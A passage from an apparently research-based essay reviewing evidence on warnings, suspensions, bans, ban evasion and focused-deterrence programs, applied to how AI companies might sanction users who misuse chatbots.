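*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) estimated the effects of warnings that Facebook itself sends to users. The study covered 412 million comments by American adults over three months in 2022. It is especially relevant to AI companies because it examined a classifier that looks for violence and incitement. If the classifier's score for a comment passes one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from most readers. If the score passes a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns its author. Authors with a recent violation also can't post for 24 hours.

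The researchers compared users whose comments scored just above a threshold with users whose comments scored just below it. In the week after a deletion, first-time offenders had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted than they otherwise would have, a reduction of roughly half from the average of 0.23 among users just below the deletion threshold. The reduction persisted after four weeks. First-time offenders also posted 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, compared with an average of 13, but this effect had largely disappeared by the fourth week. They seem to have resumed commenting while breaking the rules less often.

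People with an earlier violation also improved. Over four weeks they had 0.28 fewer comments hidden or deleted, while first-time offenders had 0.19 fewer, though the estimate for repeat offenders was less precise. The follow-up period excluded the 24-hour suspension, so the improvement can't be due to people being locked out.

Hiding a comment, which resembles silently flagging it, had no detectable effect on its author's later behavior. Deletion worked, and unlike hiding, it came with a warning. Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually already eligible for hiding, so the deletion estimate mostly compares quietly hiding a comment with removing it and telling its author. The results are what one would expect if people behave better once they know the company has noticed them.

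Another explanation is that deletion removes a comment that might have drawn angry replies. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, other participants also broke fewer rules after a deletion, so some people whose comments were deleted may have behaved better because nobody provoked them. This probably does not explain a difference that lasted four weeks. Any such benefit also would not carry over to a private conversation with a chatbot, which has no other participants.

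The Facebook estimates apply only to comments near the thresholds, and both thresholds may have been badly placed. Hiding comments with higher scores might have had more effect. Some of the apparent improvement may also have come from users phrasing threats to get past the classifier.

On Facebook, deleting a comment and warning its author cut later violations roughly in half. On Roblox, making a suspension 24 times as long cut reoffending by 6.7%. The two studies measured different things on different sites, so they can only be compared loosely, but the difference suggests that notifying users may matter more than how long they lose access. None of the studies varied the remaining factor in deterrence theory, which is how quickly the sanction follows the violation.

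### Warnings at the moment of temptation

Other researchers have tested warnings shown to people just before they do something harmful. Several of these experiments concern crimes involving child sexual abuse material, which people often commit alone at a computer and may think nobody can see. An AI user who asks for help with a crime is in a similar position.

A team led by the Australian researcher Jeremy Prichard built a men's fitness website with advertisements for a fake pornography site that claimed to show women barely over 18. The fake site was a legal stand-in for child sexual abuse material. In *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (2022), the team randomly assigned 419 people who clicked on the advertisement to see one of four warnings or none. Without a warning, 73% tried to enter the site, compared with 48% of those warned that viewing such material may be illegal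 in some countries and lead to arrest, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programs.

Another message in that experiment warned only that "Police may obtain IP addresses to track users". About half of the people who saw it tried to enter, almost the same share as among those who saw the arrest warning. This fairly directly supports the idea that people hold back when they realize they are visible.

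The team's next experiment, which had 528 participants, offered men free pornography in an advertisement if they uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports that 60% of those who saw no warning tried to enter the site. This fell to 43% among men who read that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and to 38% when the warning included an animation of a man's arrest.

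Warnings can make people turn back without threatening arrest. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, a later experiment with 474 men, tested one message about punishment and two about therapy. All three reduced attempts to enter the site. Between 35% and 47% of the men who saw a message tried to enter, compared with about three quarters of those who didn't see one.

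These effects are large, but an extra click may explain some of them. People who saw a warning had to dismiss it before they reached the fake site, while the others went straight there, and even a neutral page in between might have put some people off. The researchers recorded only one decision per person, so they don't know who looked for similar material elsewhere later. CrimeSolutions also notes that neither of the first two experiments examined subgroups, so the experiments can't show whether the warnings made certain people more determined.

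Evidence from real searches for child sexual abuse material points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. Google shows a warning above the results when software classifies a search as seeking such material. In February 2025 it replaced a message mainly about reporting abuse with one that emphasized the consequences of searching for the material and offered anonymous help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries that got the new message with five where Google showed no warning before or after the change. The new message reduced the share of sessions with another such search by 3.8 percentage points compared with the old one.

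The reduction was 5.6 points when the researchers included only European countries. They abandoned another check, which compared speakers of different languages within the same country, because the groups' trends already differed before the change. Like the Roblox experiments, the study compares one version of a sanction with another. It also followed people for only a single search session, and some of them were probably just reading about a crime in the news.

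Umbach and colleagues also describe an earlier evaluation of warnings on the pornography site Pornhub in the United Kingdom. After seeing the warning, 82% of users didn't search for abuse material again in the same session, though some of them would have stopped anyway. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *reThink Chatbot Evaluation Report* adds that such searches declined during the project, in which Pornhub displayed 4.4 million warnings. Some people may have stopped looking, and others may have gone to a different site.

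A warning can also influence whether people seek help. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, tested different messages on Ahmia, a dark-web search engine whose users are especially hard to identify. The share of warnings that led to a click on an anonymous self-help program rose from 8.73% before the campaign to 15.67% during it. A message about the harm caused by abuse material had the strongest effect. But a click doesn't show that the person stopped looking for the material.

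### Intruders who have already broken in

Warnings seem to work less well on people who are already committed to an offense. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), the criminologist David Maimon and colleagues set up computers for hackers to break into and showed some of the intruders a warning banner. They ran two experiments, the larger with 3,768 break-ins.

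The warning banner shortened intrusions but didn't end them immediately or make them less frequent. It shortened repeated intrusions less on computers with fast connections, which may be more useful to an attacker. The intruders became more cautious but didn't give up, a pattern called restrictive deterrence.

A later experiment on an American university's network examined what intruders did once inside. Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, found that a warning banner made intruders with limited access less likely to enter commands to explore the system or change file permissions. It had no effect on those with administrator privileges, who had full control of the computer. These intruders may have been more skilled, or may have thought they could cover their tracks.

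The banner neither improved nor worsened the administrators' behavior. An AI company should probably expect a similar result when it warns an experienced hacker. Its warnings are more likely to change the behavior of someone who is still experimenting, for whom the legal risks would be new.

### Why one study found reactance

The Zhihu study seems to contradict much of this evidence, because temporarily banned users returned to the Chinese question-and-answer site and posted more answers of lower quality. Part of the explanation is that the Zhihu team measured the number and quality of answers, while Roblox and Facebook counted violations. A user could easily return from a ban in a bad mood and write several rude answers, but still take care not to break a rule that would get them banned again.

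The comparison groups also differ. The Zhihu researchers compared banned users with unbanned ones, and Roblox compared two groups of suspended users. Let *D* be the number of violations that a suspension prevents through deterrence, and *R* the number it causes through reactance. The total effect of a suspension, compared with no sanction, is *R* − *D*. The Roblox experiments measured something else:

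one day compared with one hour = (*R*<sub>day</sub> − *R*<sub>hour</sub>) − (*D*<sub>day</sub> − *D*<sub>hour</sub>)

If a suspension makes people about equally angry whatever its length, *R*<sub>day</sub> and *R*<sub>hour</sub> almost cancel out. The experiments would then detect only the additional deterrence from the longer suspension, however much anger both suspensions caused.

Facebook users posted less in the week after the platform deleted one of their comments, whereas Zhihu users posted more after a ban. The Facebook estimate is probably more reliable because it compares users on either side of a threshold for deletion, who should be more alike than banned and unbanned users. Zhihu's bans were also public, while Facebook gave other users no sign that it had deleted a comment. Public embarrassment may have made Zhihu users more defiant. An AI company's warning is private, like Facebook's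 deletions.

The findings agree more closely about timing. On Roblox, longer suspensions produced the largest relative reduction in reoffending among first-time violators, and on Zhihu, reactance was strongest after the first ban. Both could be true because a first sanction is the biggest surprise, and users learn less from later ones. They learn from the first that the company is watching, which may make them more careful, and that it has judged them, which may make them angry.

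However, an AI company shouldn't rely too much on this pattern. On Roblox, the percentage-point reduction was no larger for first-time violators than for repeat violators, and on Facebook, repeat offenders improved at least as much as first-time offenders. On Zhihu, the angriest users may have left the platform.

A trial could test whether deterrence and reactance are both strongest at the start by randomly assigning first-time violators to a warning or a silent block, then counting both rule violations and hostile messages that stay within the rules. If both are strongest then, warned users would break fewer rules than silently blocked users, but their permitted messages would be more hostile.

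## How banned users return or move elsewhere

The experiments on warnings and suspensions counted violations on a single site, so a user who took the same behavior elsewhere could be counted as having stopped. Banned users often return under another name or move to a service with looser rules, but the ban has backfired only if they then do more harm. On social media, some banned users seem to become more hateful, though they usually reach far fewer people. For AI services, the clearest evidence is about organized groups, which were unlikely to give up after one ban anyway.

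Displacement and backfire can look the same to a researcher who studies only the platform a banned user moves to, because abuse rises there in both cases. Suppose a man posts ten abusive messages a week on Twitter and five on Gab, a social network with very little moderation, and Twitter then bans him. If he now posts 15 a week on Gab, his abuse there has tripled but his total hasn't changed. If he posts 25, he has become more abusive. If he posts eight, he has become less abusive, even though he posts more abuse on Gab than before.

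### New accounts on the same site

Many people who evade a ban do so quickly. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each a banned account and one that the same person opened after the ban. Half of the new accounts appeared within five days. Their owners tended to edit some of the same pages and write in a similar style. Wikipedia banned the new accounts as well, and 68% of them didn't last as long as the ones they replaced. The median lifespan fell from 18 days to three and a half.

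Most of these people seem to have carried on as before. Their new accounts made more edits per day, which might suggest that the ban had provoked them, but contained about as many swear words as the old ones and slightly fewer sexual terms. Those whose second account outlasted the first swore less on the second, which could mean that they were behaving a little better or only that they were avoiding detection.

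The study covers only people whom Wikipedia caught twice. It leaves out anyone who returned and edited responsibly, so it makes evaders look worse than they are on average. It also leaves out anyone whose new account moderators never connected to the old one. That group may be large, since Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit statistics suggesting that moderators there identify only 10% of evaders. Suspended Roblox users probably continued on other accounts too.

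Evaders already differed from other malicious users before their first ban. Their original accounts had lasted a median of 18 days, compared with four hours for malicious accounts whose owners weren't known to have returned. Evaders had also sworn less. They seem to have been more invested in the site and more careful. A simple statistical model could use such differences to rank a future evader as more likely to evade than a non-evader 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

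Banned groups also return. Shiffman's *How User Content Creation Changes the Impact of Social Media Enforcement* gives the example of the "Stop the Steal" group, copies of which quickly appeared on Facebook after the company removed the original. Shiffman argues that such returns are more likely when a ban destroys a community than when it silences one broadcaster, because every member has lost something. A person who uses a chatbot alone loses neither a community nor an audience, so this motive for returning is mostly absent, though they may still want the tool back.

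### Suspended Twitter and Reddit users on Gab

*Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, by Ali, Saeed and colleagues, linked accounts suspended by Twitter and Reddit to accounts on Gab. The researchers started with 29 million Gab posts from 2016 to 2018 and looked for suspended accounts with the same usernames. They then used a classifier, which was right about 94.5% of the time, to decide whether each pair belonged to one person. This left 3,074 pairs from Twitter and 5,216 from Reddit. About 59% of the Twitter users whose dates the researchers could compare, and 76% of the Reddit users, had opened their Gab account after their last activity on the site that suspended them.

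Banned users who moved to Gab posted more often there than they had on Twitter or Reddit, and their posts were more toxic on average. But among those from Twitter, about 60% became slightly less toxic, while 20% became much more toxic. Their average number of followers fell from 7,764 on Twitter to 167 on Gab.

The study is good evidence of displacement but weaker evidence of backfire. It started with people who were on Gab, so it missed anyone who gave up after a suspension. It had no comparison group of similar users whom Twitter and Reddit had not suspended. Ali and colleagues also didn't know why the sites had suspended these accounts. They note that people who keep the same username are probably more active users trying to regain their followers.

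Banned users' higher activity on a new site may be misleading, because they can no longer post on the old one. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared two groups of verified users on Gettr, a site much like Twitter: 454 whom Twitter had banned and 1,588 who still used Twitter. On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others, but 69% of the others were active on Twitter. The banned users were therefore no more active overall than similar people who still had both sites.

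The banned users also showed no statistically significant tendency to write more toxic posts on Gettr than the other group did. People with accounts on both sites were more toxic on Twitter than on Gettr. Mekacher and colleagues suggest that this was because they had political opponents to attack on Twitter, while almost everyone on Gettr agreed with them.

### A closer test of backfire

The best evidence that a ban can make people worse comes from *Banned* (Mitts, 2021), which tracked about 30,000 people with accounts on both Twitter and Gab. Twitter suspended 2,200 of them between September 2020 and February 2021, and 745 of those were posting on Gab. Mitts matched these 745 with unsuspended people who had posted similar amounts of hate speech on Gab, then compared how the two groups changed. Since everyone was on Gab from the start, the result can't be due to which people chose to move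 there.

Mitts used machine-learning models to score the hatefulness of each post and combined the scores into an index from 0 to 10. The suspended users started at about 2.6. In the month after suspension, their score rose by 0.45 points more than that of the matched users, an increase of about 17%. For individual types of hate speech, such as posts against Jews or immigrants, the increase ranged from 13% to 21%. Over 90 days, the difference shrank to 0.30 points and was no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold.

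Moving the same posts from Twitter to Gab probably doesn't explain this rise. The index measures how hateful the average post was, and in the sample as a whole, tweets scored much lower than Gab posts (1.1 compared with 3.1), so tweets that moved to Gab unchanged would probably have lowered the average. A later public summary by Mitts reports that suspended users published more than three times as many posts containing hateful keywords. That count is harder to interpret than the index, because it could rise just from people posting more on Gab after losing Twitter.

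The main threat to the study is the timing of Twitter's suspensions, which peaked in two campaigns, one in late September 2020 against followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory and one after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The people Twitter suspended may have been angrier about those events than the matched users were, and might have become more hateful even without being suspended. Mitts found no sign that their hate speech had been rising faster before suspension, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

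The suspended users also became more than twice as likely to complain about content moderation, and many wrote that the ban felt like an attack on their political views. Defiance theory would predict this. *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* (Stabile, 2025), a review of Mitts's later book, reports that they also engaged more with content from the Oath Keepers, an American militia. Engaging with a militia's content is more worrying than writing ruder posts, though most people who do it never attack anyone.

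The people whom banned users meet may matter as much as the ban. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (Russo, Verginer and colleagues, 2022) studied about 70,000 users of three communities that Reddit had banned. Those who joined the communities' new websites while still using Reddit became more toxic on Reddit than similar users who didn't join. The effect grew with time and with exposure to the new site. If contact with other users on these sites causes most of the effect, someone who leaves one chatbot for another and talks to nobody else is less likely to experience it.

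### Who follows a banned community

A fringe site can look more extreme than the forum it replaced even if nobody's behavior changes, because the least committed members don't move. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examined two Reddit communities that set up their own websites after sanctions. One was r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit had stopped most members from posting. The other was r/Incels, for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, which Reddit had banned. The study compared the 120 days before each sanction with the 120 days after.

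Both communities shrank. Daily posts fell by 55% for the Trump supporters and 73% for the incels, and fewer new people joined. But the remaining members each posted far more, so at first glance the sanctions seemed to have motivated them.

| Average posts per person in 120 days | Trump supporters | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on Reddit, before | 37 | 20 |
| Everyone on the new website, after | 73 | 181 |
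| Identified movers, while still on Reddit | 127 | 320 |

The last row accounts for most of the increase. By matching usernames, the researchers identified 8,651 Trump supporters and 286 incels who used both sites. These people had already been several times as active as the average member, and after moving, the typical one posted roughly 40% less in the Trump community and 30% less in the incel one. The least active quarter posted more and the most active quarter posted much less, but some of this would have happened anyway, since people tend to return to normal after an unusually quiet or busy month.

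Which users move affects a new site's toxicity as well as its activity. *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities*, a 2022 study of similar groups, found that more toxic and more emotional users were more likely to move, so a new site's average toxicity would be high from its first day. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that after the Trump community moved, it had more toxic posts about its usual enemies, but they found no significant change among the incels.

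Two other Reddit communities moved to a site called Voat, where their members were generally much more toxic than they had been on Reddit, according to *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023). In the QAnon community GreatAwakening, toxicity rose more among people who had left Reddit completely. In FatPeopleHate, which mocked overweight people, it rose more among those who still used Reddit, so leaving Reddit completely doesn't reliably predict who will become more toxic.

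How often users talk about moving to another site is a poor measure of how many moved. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted 180 posts and comments in FatPeopleHate's Voat community in the 90 days before Reddit's ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after. The share that mentioned moving between sites fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, even though the number of such messages rose from about 7 to about 260. The share alone could wrongly suggest that interest in moving had faded. In GreatAwakening, discussion of bans and censorship may have risen, but talk of moving did not clearly rise.

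Closing an entire site can shift almost all of its users' activity to similar sites. Horta Ribeiro (2024), in *Content Moderation in Online Platforms*, used panel data on Americans' computer and phone use to study what happened when Parler, a social network popular with the far right, went offline in early 2021. Parler's users became more likely to visit other fringe sites, and their overall use of such sites didn't fall significantly. By contrast, *No Easy Way Out* (2023) cites research finding that only about half of the QAnon users on Voat moved to a site called Poal when Voat shut down.

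### Smaller audiences

A ban can reduce the harm a person does even if it makes them angrier, because fewer people hear them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) covers the bans of three far-right figures, Alex Jones, Milo Yiannopoulos and Owen Benjamin. Over the following six months, tweets about them fell by an average of 92%. Their supporters tweeted about 13% less and became about 6% less toxic. These figures cover only Twitter, but *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that attention to banned influencers declined across the internet as a whole.

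Neither study shows how the influencers themselves behaved after their bans. Jones may have become more extreme, less extreme or neither. That may reasonably not matter to a company that wants less harassment on its own site, but it would matter a lot to someone worried about an attack.

Jeremy Blackburn, one of the Gab researchers, similarly says in Binghamton University's *Study shows users banned from social platforms go elsewhere with increased toxicity* that the followers who stay with a banned person are probably the most committed and may now see more extreme material. He notes that people used Parler to plan much of the Capitol attack, although it had far fewer users.

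Newcomers can also harm the site that receives them. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) examined ordinary Voat forums that were not created for banned groups. Voat's humor forum ended up twice as toxic as its Reddit equivalent. Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023) found that after the bans that followed the Capitol attack, language on Gab became more toxic, while toxicity on Reddit and Twitter rose briefly and then returned to normal. Both studies describe changes in whole communities, which could reflect who arrived as well as how those people changed.

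A social media ban can shrink a person's audience, but an AI ban has hardly any of that benefit. A man who describes violent fantasies to ChatGPT has no followers there to lose. Fraudsters and propagandists do need an audience, but they reach it by email or social media, which they can still use after losing a chatbot account. An AI ban removes the chatbot's help, so its value depends on how useful that help was and how easily the person can replace it.

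### Organized groups expect to lose accounts

Extremist organizations adapt to bans by dividing their activity between platforms. Mitts's 2025 book *Safe Havens for Hate* follows 114 militant and hate groups across 67 platforms. In an interview with Wang (2025), published as *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*, Mitts explained that the groups organize on smaller sites with weak enforcement but keep using the largest ones to spread milder material. Groups as different as the Taliban and the Proud Boys adapt in similar ways, which suggests they are responding to the same incentives and not just to anger at being banned.

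*Whack-a-Mole No More* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025) questions how Mitts's book measures strictness. Mitts counted the types of content that each platform's written rules prohibit, but platforms don't always enforce their rules, and extremists may care more about what is enforced. The site that users move to can also remove them. Stabile describes how TamTam, a smaller messaging service, removed more than a dozen white supremacist channels after white supremacists began moving there from Telegram in late 2022.

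Bans may also do little to break up a group's following. *Subdued but Unbroken* analyzed 12 million tweets by about 9,000 supporters of the Proud Boys, a far-right American group. After Twitter banned the group, its supporters remained about as cohesive as before.

OpenAI has reported that organized users of AI also spread their work across platforms and models. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who spread the work over many ChatGPT accounts. The developer was already doing this before OpenAI banned anyone, so it was a precaution rather than a reaction to a ban.

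These cases show that people who had already settled on a goal persisted, but not whether a sanction would make a borderline user dangerous. Threat reports also include only cases that a company caught and chose to publish, and a company would have no interest in publishing the case of a lonely teenager who stopped after a ban.

A second account can still be dangerous when its user is acting alone. OpenAI's late discovery of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's other account shows a gap in detection, but it isn't evidence that the ban made the attacker more violent.

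### Downloadable models

Unlike banned Twitter users, banned chatbot users can download a model and run it themselves. Such models are called *open-weight* because anyone can obtain their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) puts the best of them about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. An expert who loses access to a closed model therefore gives up little capability.

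In practice, the gap is wider for most people because the most capable open models need expensive hardware. Someone with an ordinary laptop would have to use a weaker model or rent access from a company, which might have its own rules. But many kinds of harm don't require the best model; a person brooding over a grudge, for example, mainly needs one that will keep talking to them.

For that person, the larger change is the lack of oversight. A model on a home computer may still refuse some requests, but no company can review the conversation, notice that the user is getting worse, send a warning, alert a parent or offer help. If a ban leads a borderline user to such a model, the company that issued the ban has given up its chance to intervene later.

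Whether this makes bans backfire overall depends on how many people move and how much riskier they become. Let *r*<sub>stay</sub> be the chance that a user does serious harm if the company leaves the account open. Let *r*<sub>quit</sub> be the chance if a ban makes them stop using AI for this purpose, and *r*<sub>move</sub> the chance if they switch to an unmonitored model. A ban causes more harm than it prevents when the share who move exceeds:

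break-even share = (*r*<sub>stay</sub> − *r*<sub>quit</sub>) ÷ (*r*<sub>move</sub> − *r*<sub>quit</sub>)

In an invented example, the chance of misuse is 1% for users who stay, 0.5% for those who quit and 2% for those who move elsewhere. A ban would then increase misuse if more than one third of banned users moved (0.5 ÷ 1.5). If the chance after moving were only 1.2%, more than 70% would have to move. If moving were no riskier than staying, the ban couldn't backfire in this way, however many users moved.

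The formula treats all users alike, which the Reddit studies warn against. If the most dangerous users are also the most likely to move, comparing movers with everyone else will exaggerate how much moving adds to the risk. The formula also assumes that quitting is safer than staying, which may be wrong for someone the chatbot was encouraging to see a doctor.

There are few reported cases of people moving elsewhere after a sanction or refusal, and they involve legitimate work, such as reverse engineering and Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in. These cases make it plausible that banned users would do the same, but they don't show how many do or whether any become more dangerous. People who say they will leave may also not do so.

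Researchers can't answer these questions from an AI company's own records. A panel like the one in the Parler study could show whether banned users visit other chatbots, but it might miss their use of a model running offline. Researchers could also repeat Mitts's approach with volunteers who already use both a commercial chatbot and a downloaded one, and compare what they ask the downloaded model before and after a suspension. This would require many volunteers to observe enough suspensions, and people planning something harmful would be unlikely to sign up.

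## How call-ins combine a warning with help

Focused deterrence combines warnings with offers of help and, unlike a ban, depends on staying in contact. Police and community members tell people face to face that the authorities consider them high risk. If openly labeling people this way tends to provoke violence, these programs are a good place to look for that effect. Shootings have usually fallen where cities used the method. There is less evidence about the people who were warned, and it is more mixed, but the randomized trials haven't shown that they got worse on average.

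### From Boston to Baltimore

In the mid-1990s, researchers, police and social services in Boston studied the city's youth homicides. They found that most came from disputes among a very small number of gang members already known to police. They responded with Operation Ceasefire. Officials told gangs in person that a shooting would bring a crackdown on the group responsible, while outreach workers urged members to stop shooting and accept help. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists a 63% citywide fall in youth gang violence, which lasted five years until Boston diluted the program.

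Many American cities have since copied the method. *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* (Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Baltimore launched in January 2022 in its Western police district, one of the most violent in the country.

Every week, police and other law enforcement agencies review recent local shootings. They investigate and try to arrest the people they suspect of a shooting. They refer others for a warning because they think those people may soon shoot someone or get shot. These can include a shooting victim's friend or brother who might want revenge. By mid-2023 the program had selected 97 people for arrest and 179 for a warning. Of those 179, 30% had survived an earlier shooting.

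A detective, an outreach worker and a community member usually deliver the warning together, in a visit to one person. In a call-in, they instead address several members of a group at once. Baltimore held only one call-in in the first 18 months, for eight people. Call-ins were more central in Detroit, where probation and parole officers typically required people to attend, according to Michigan State University (2018).

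In Baltimore, the team tells the person that they are at high risk of being involved in a shooting, and that violence will bring focused police attention. The community member, who might be a pastor or a local activist, then condemns the shootings and the harm they do to the neighborhood. The outreach worker explains what help is available, such as counseling, job training, emergency relocation or a small grant. CNA (2024), an American research organization, summarizes the threat in the usual message as "We know who you are, and continued violence will not be tolerated."

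The threat covers more than prosecution for a shooting. Police and prosecutors can "pull levers", which means using every legal power they have over a violent group. They may serve old warrants, follow up open investigations, disrupt drug sales, enforce traffic laws or tighten probation conditions. After the next shooting, they are supposed to do this to the group responsible, then tell other groups what happened and why. In Baltimore, the team first warned members of a group based in the Poe Homes housing development. Two months later the authorities arrested some of them, and a court case against 11 people followed. The eight people at the call-in that September belonged to the same group.

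Officials try to keep the label from sounding like a judgment of the person. Braga, MacDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Focused deterrence, strategic management, and effective gun violence prevention*, write that a warning should explain that officials chose the person for serious violent behavior, not gang membership. This is close to Braithwaite's advice to condemn the act but let the person back in. In Stockton, California, officials call individual warnings "safety meetings" and talk about the person's own risk of getting hurt. That is easier to accept than being called dangerous, even if the police will be watching the person either way.

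### What 50 evaluations found

*Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) combines 50 evaluations that had a comparison group. On average, focused deterrence reduced crime by 23%. In the nine randomized trials, the average reduction was 16%. Programs against gang and group gun violence had the largest effects.

Bias in the other 41 evaluations may explain part of the gap. Cities tend to adopt focused deterrence when violence is extreme, and some of the later fall in violence would have happened anyway. In *Another Chance Fund Focused Deterrence*, Brennan, McPherson and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of an earlier edition of the review, which had 24 studies and no randomized trials. They also point to signs that researchers published favorable results more readily than unfavorable ones, and conclude that those 24 studies didn't justify calling the method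 effective. The nine trials partly answer these criticisms, because random assignment protects against the bias from cities adopting the method when violence is extreme, though not against selective publication.

The trials also tested something different. Nearly all of them warned individuals, while the original method warns whole groups. Kapustin and colleagues argue that this matters because shootings lead to retaliation, so preventing one can prevent others. Suppose, as an invented example, that each shooting provokes an average of 0.4 more. Preventing one shooting then prevents

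1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 shootings

A trial that follows only the people it warned would count the first of these and miss most of the rest. If someone in the comparison group held back from retaliating, that restraint would even make the program look less effective.

According to Kapustin and colleagues, only one randomized trial has tested a group-based program. In that trial, in the West Midlands of England, members of organized crime groups assigned to the program were 35% less likely to be arrested than members of the comparison groups. This fits the retaliation argument, but it is a single result, and these groups may have little in common with American street gangs.

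Missed warnings also lower the estimates, because a trial normally compares everyone assigned to a warning, including people nobody could find, with everyone who wasn't assigned to one. If a warning cut crime by 23% among those who heard it but reached only 70% of the people assigned to it, the trial would show a reduction of about 16%. This can't be the full explanation, because the studies of whole neighborhoods also include people the program never reached.

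### The fall in shootings in Baltimore

To estimate what would have happened in the Western district without the program, Kapustin and colleagues used other parts of Baltimore that didn't have it yet. They gave the most weight to areas where violence had followed a similar trend before 2022, then calculated

effect = change in the Western district − weighted change in the comparison areas

Over the first 18 months, the number of people shot or killed was 30% lower than expected, or about 71 fewer victims. Carjackings fell by 39%, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing several types of crime. Robberies and other serious assaults didn't clearly change.

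The violence doesn't seem to have moved elsewhere. Estimates for neighboring areas, and for a district whose gangs had ties to those in the Western district, all pointed toward less crime, though none was statistically significant. Total arrests in the Western district stayed about the same, while arrests for serious violent crimes rose by 81% from a low base. The police went from making about one arrest for every 13 reported violent crimes to about one for every ten.

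Recorded crime can also fall because residents stop calling the police. To check this, the researchers compared emergency calls with gunfire picked up by microphones around the city, and the ratio barely changed. But the microphones recorded only 8.6% fewer incidents of gunfire, a fall that could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that fewer people were hit is stronger than the evidence that people fired fewer shots.

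Several of the researchers have helped Baltimore run or expand the program, some for pay, though Kapustin and Chalfin report no such ties. The main result held up when the team changed the comparison areas and the statistical method.

The citywide estimate is less certain. Baltimore's homicide rate fell by about 60% between 2022 and 2025, and over those four years it was about 25% below a comparison built from other large cities. Another common way of building the comparison gave a much smaller difference that wasn't statistically significant. The city also got a new chief prosecutor and went through other changes while the program was expanding to other districts in stages.

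It is not clear which part of the program worked. Kapustin and colleagues estimate that jailing people prevented about seven of the 71 shootings and that services prevented four or five. Both figures are probably too low because they count only shootings in which participants would have been the victims. Fear of arrest may explain much of the rest, but the researchers inferred this mainly from interviews and from the number of shootings left unexplained.

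### Did the people who got warnings change?

A neighborhood can become safer even if a warning makes some people more violent. Braga and colleagues acknowledge in their Stockton study that area crime figures can't show directly whether the people in a program changed. Of the 24 evaluations in the earlier review, 21 measured crime across neighborhoods or cities, and only one measured it for individuals.

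In Baltimore, Kapustin and colleagues compared 103 people referred for a warning in 2022 with similar people elsewhere in the city. They detected no change in arrests, but their estimate was too imprecise to show whether the warnings worked. About 7% of the warned group would have been arrested in a typical quarter without the warning. The margin of error ran from a drop of about seven percentage points to a rise of about nine, so the warnings could have ended arrests completely or more than doubled them.

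The researchers also spoke to 24 people in interviews and focus groups. Many said the warning had made them more afraid of arrest, and some had started avoiding certain friends and places. One man cut himself off from everybody and stopped going to the store near his house. Another said of hearing the letter at his parole office, "that really woke me up." But the researchers chose people who were actively using the program's services, so they were unlikely to meet anyone the warning had enraged. Isolation may also harm a lonely person who confides in a chatbot, even if it helps a man whose friends shoot people.

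More data come from Stockton, where Braga and colleagues compared 1,080 gang members who were warned between 2019 and 2021 with 1,152 unwarned members of gangs with no known links to theirs. The warned group had 37% fewer arrests for violence than expected, and their odds of getting shot were 40% lower. Only 192 of them used the services they were offered. But the city chose whom to warn, and the two groups differed somewhat in age and race, so the statistical adjustments may have missed other differences.

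Randomized trials avoid that problem. Kapustin and colleagues and Braga and colleagues summarize several, including one by Davis, Meares and Arnesen (2024), in *Improving Programming in Juvenile Detention*, and one by Aboaba, Chalfin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crime Be Deterred at Low Cost?*

| Place | People assigned to a warning | Compared with those not assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Cook County, Illinois | Teenagers about to leave detention | 18% fewer arrests, including 43% fewer for violence |
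| Sacramento, California | Prolific offenders | 21% less reoffending over 12 months, on the edge of statistical significance |
| Melbourne, Australia | Frequent offenders | Significantly fewer arrests |
| New York State | People on parole with a violent conviction or gun arrest | 15% fewer parole violations, no notable fall in arrests |

These results are better evidence than arrest figures usually are. In Sacramento, officers told people to expect regular unannounced visits. Closer watching should have led to more arrests, but arrests fell. In New York, parole violations fell mainly because fewer people absconded. If the meetings had alienated people from the authorities, one would expect more of them to abscond.

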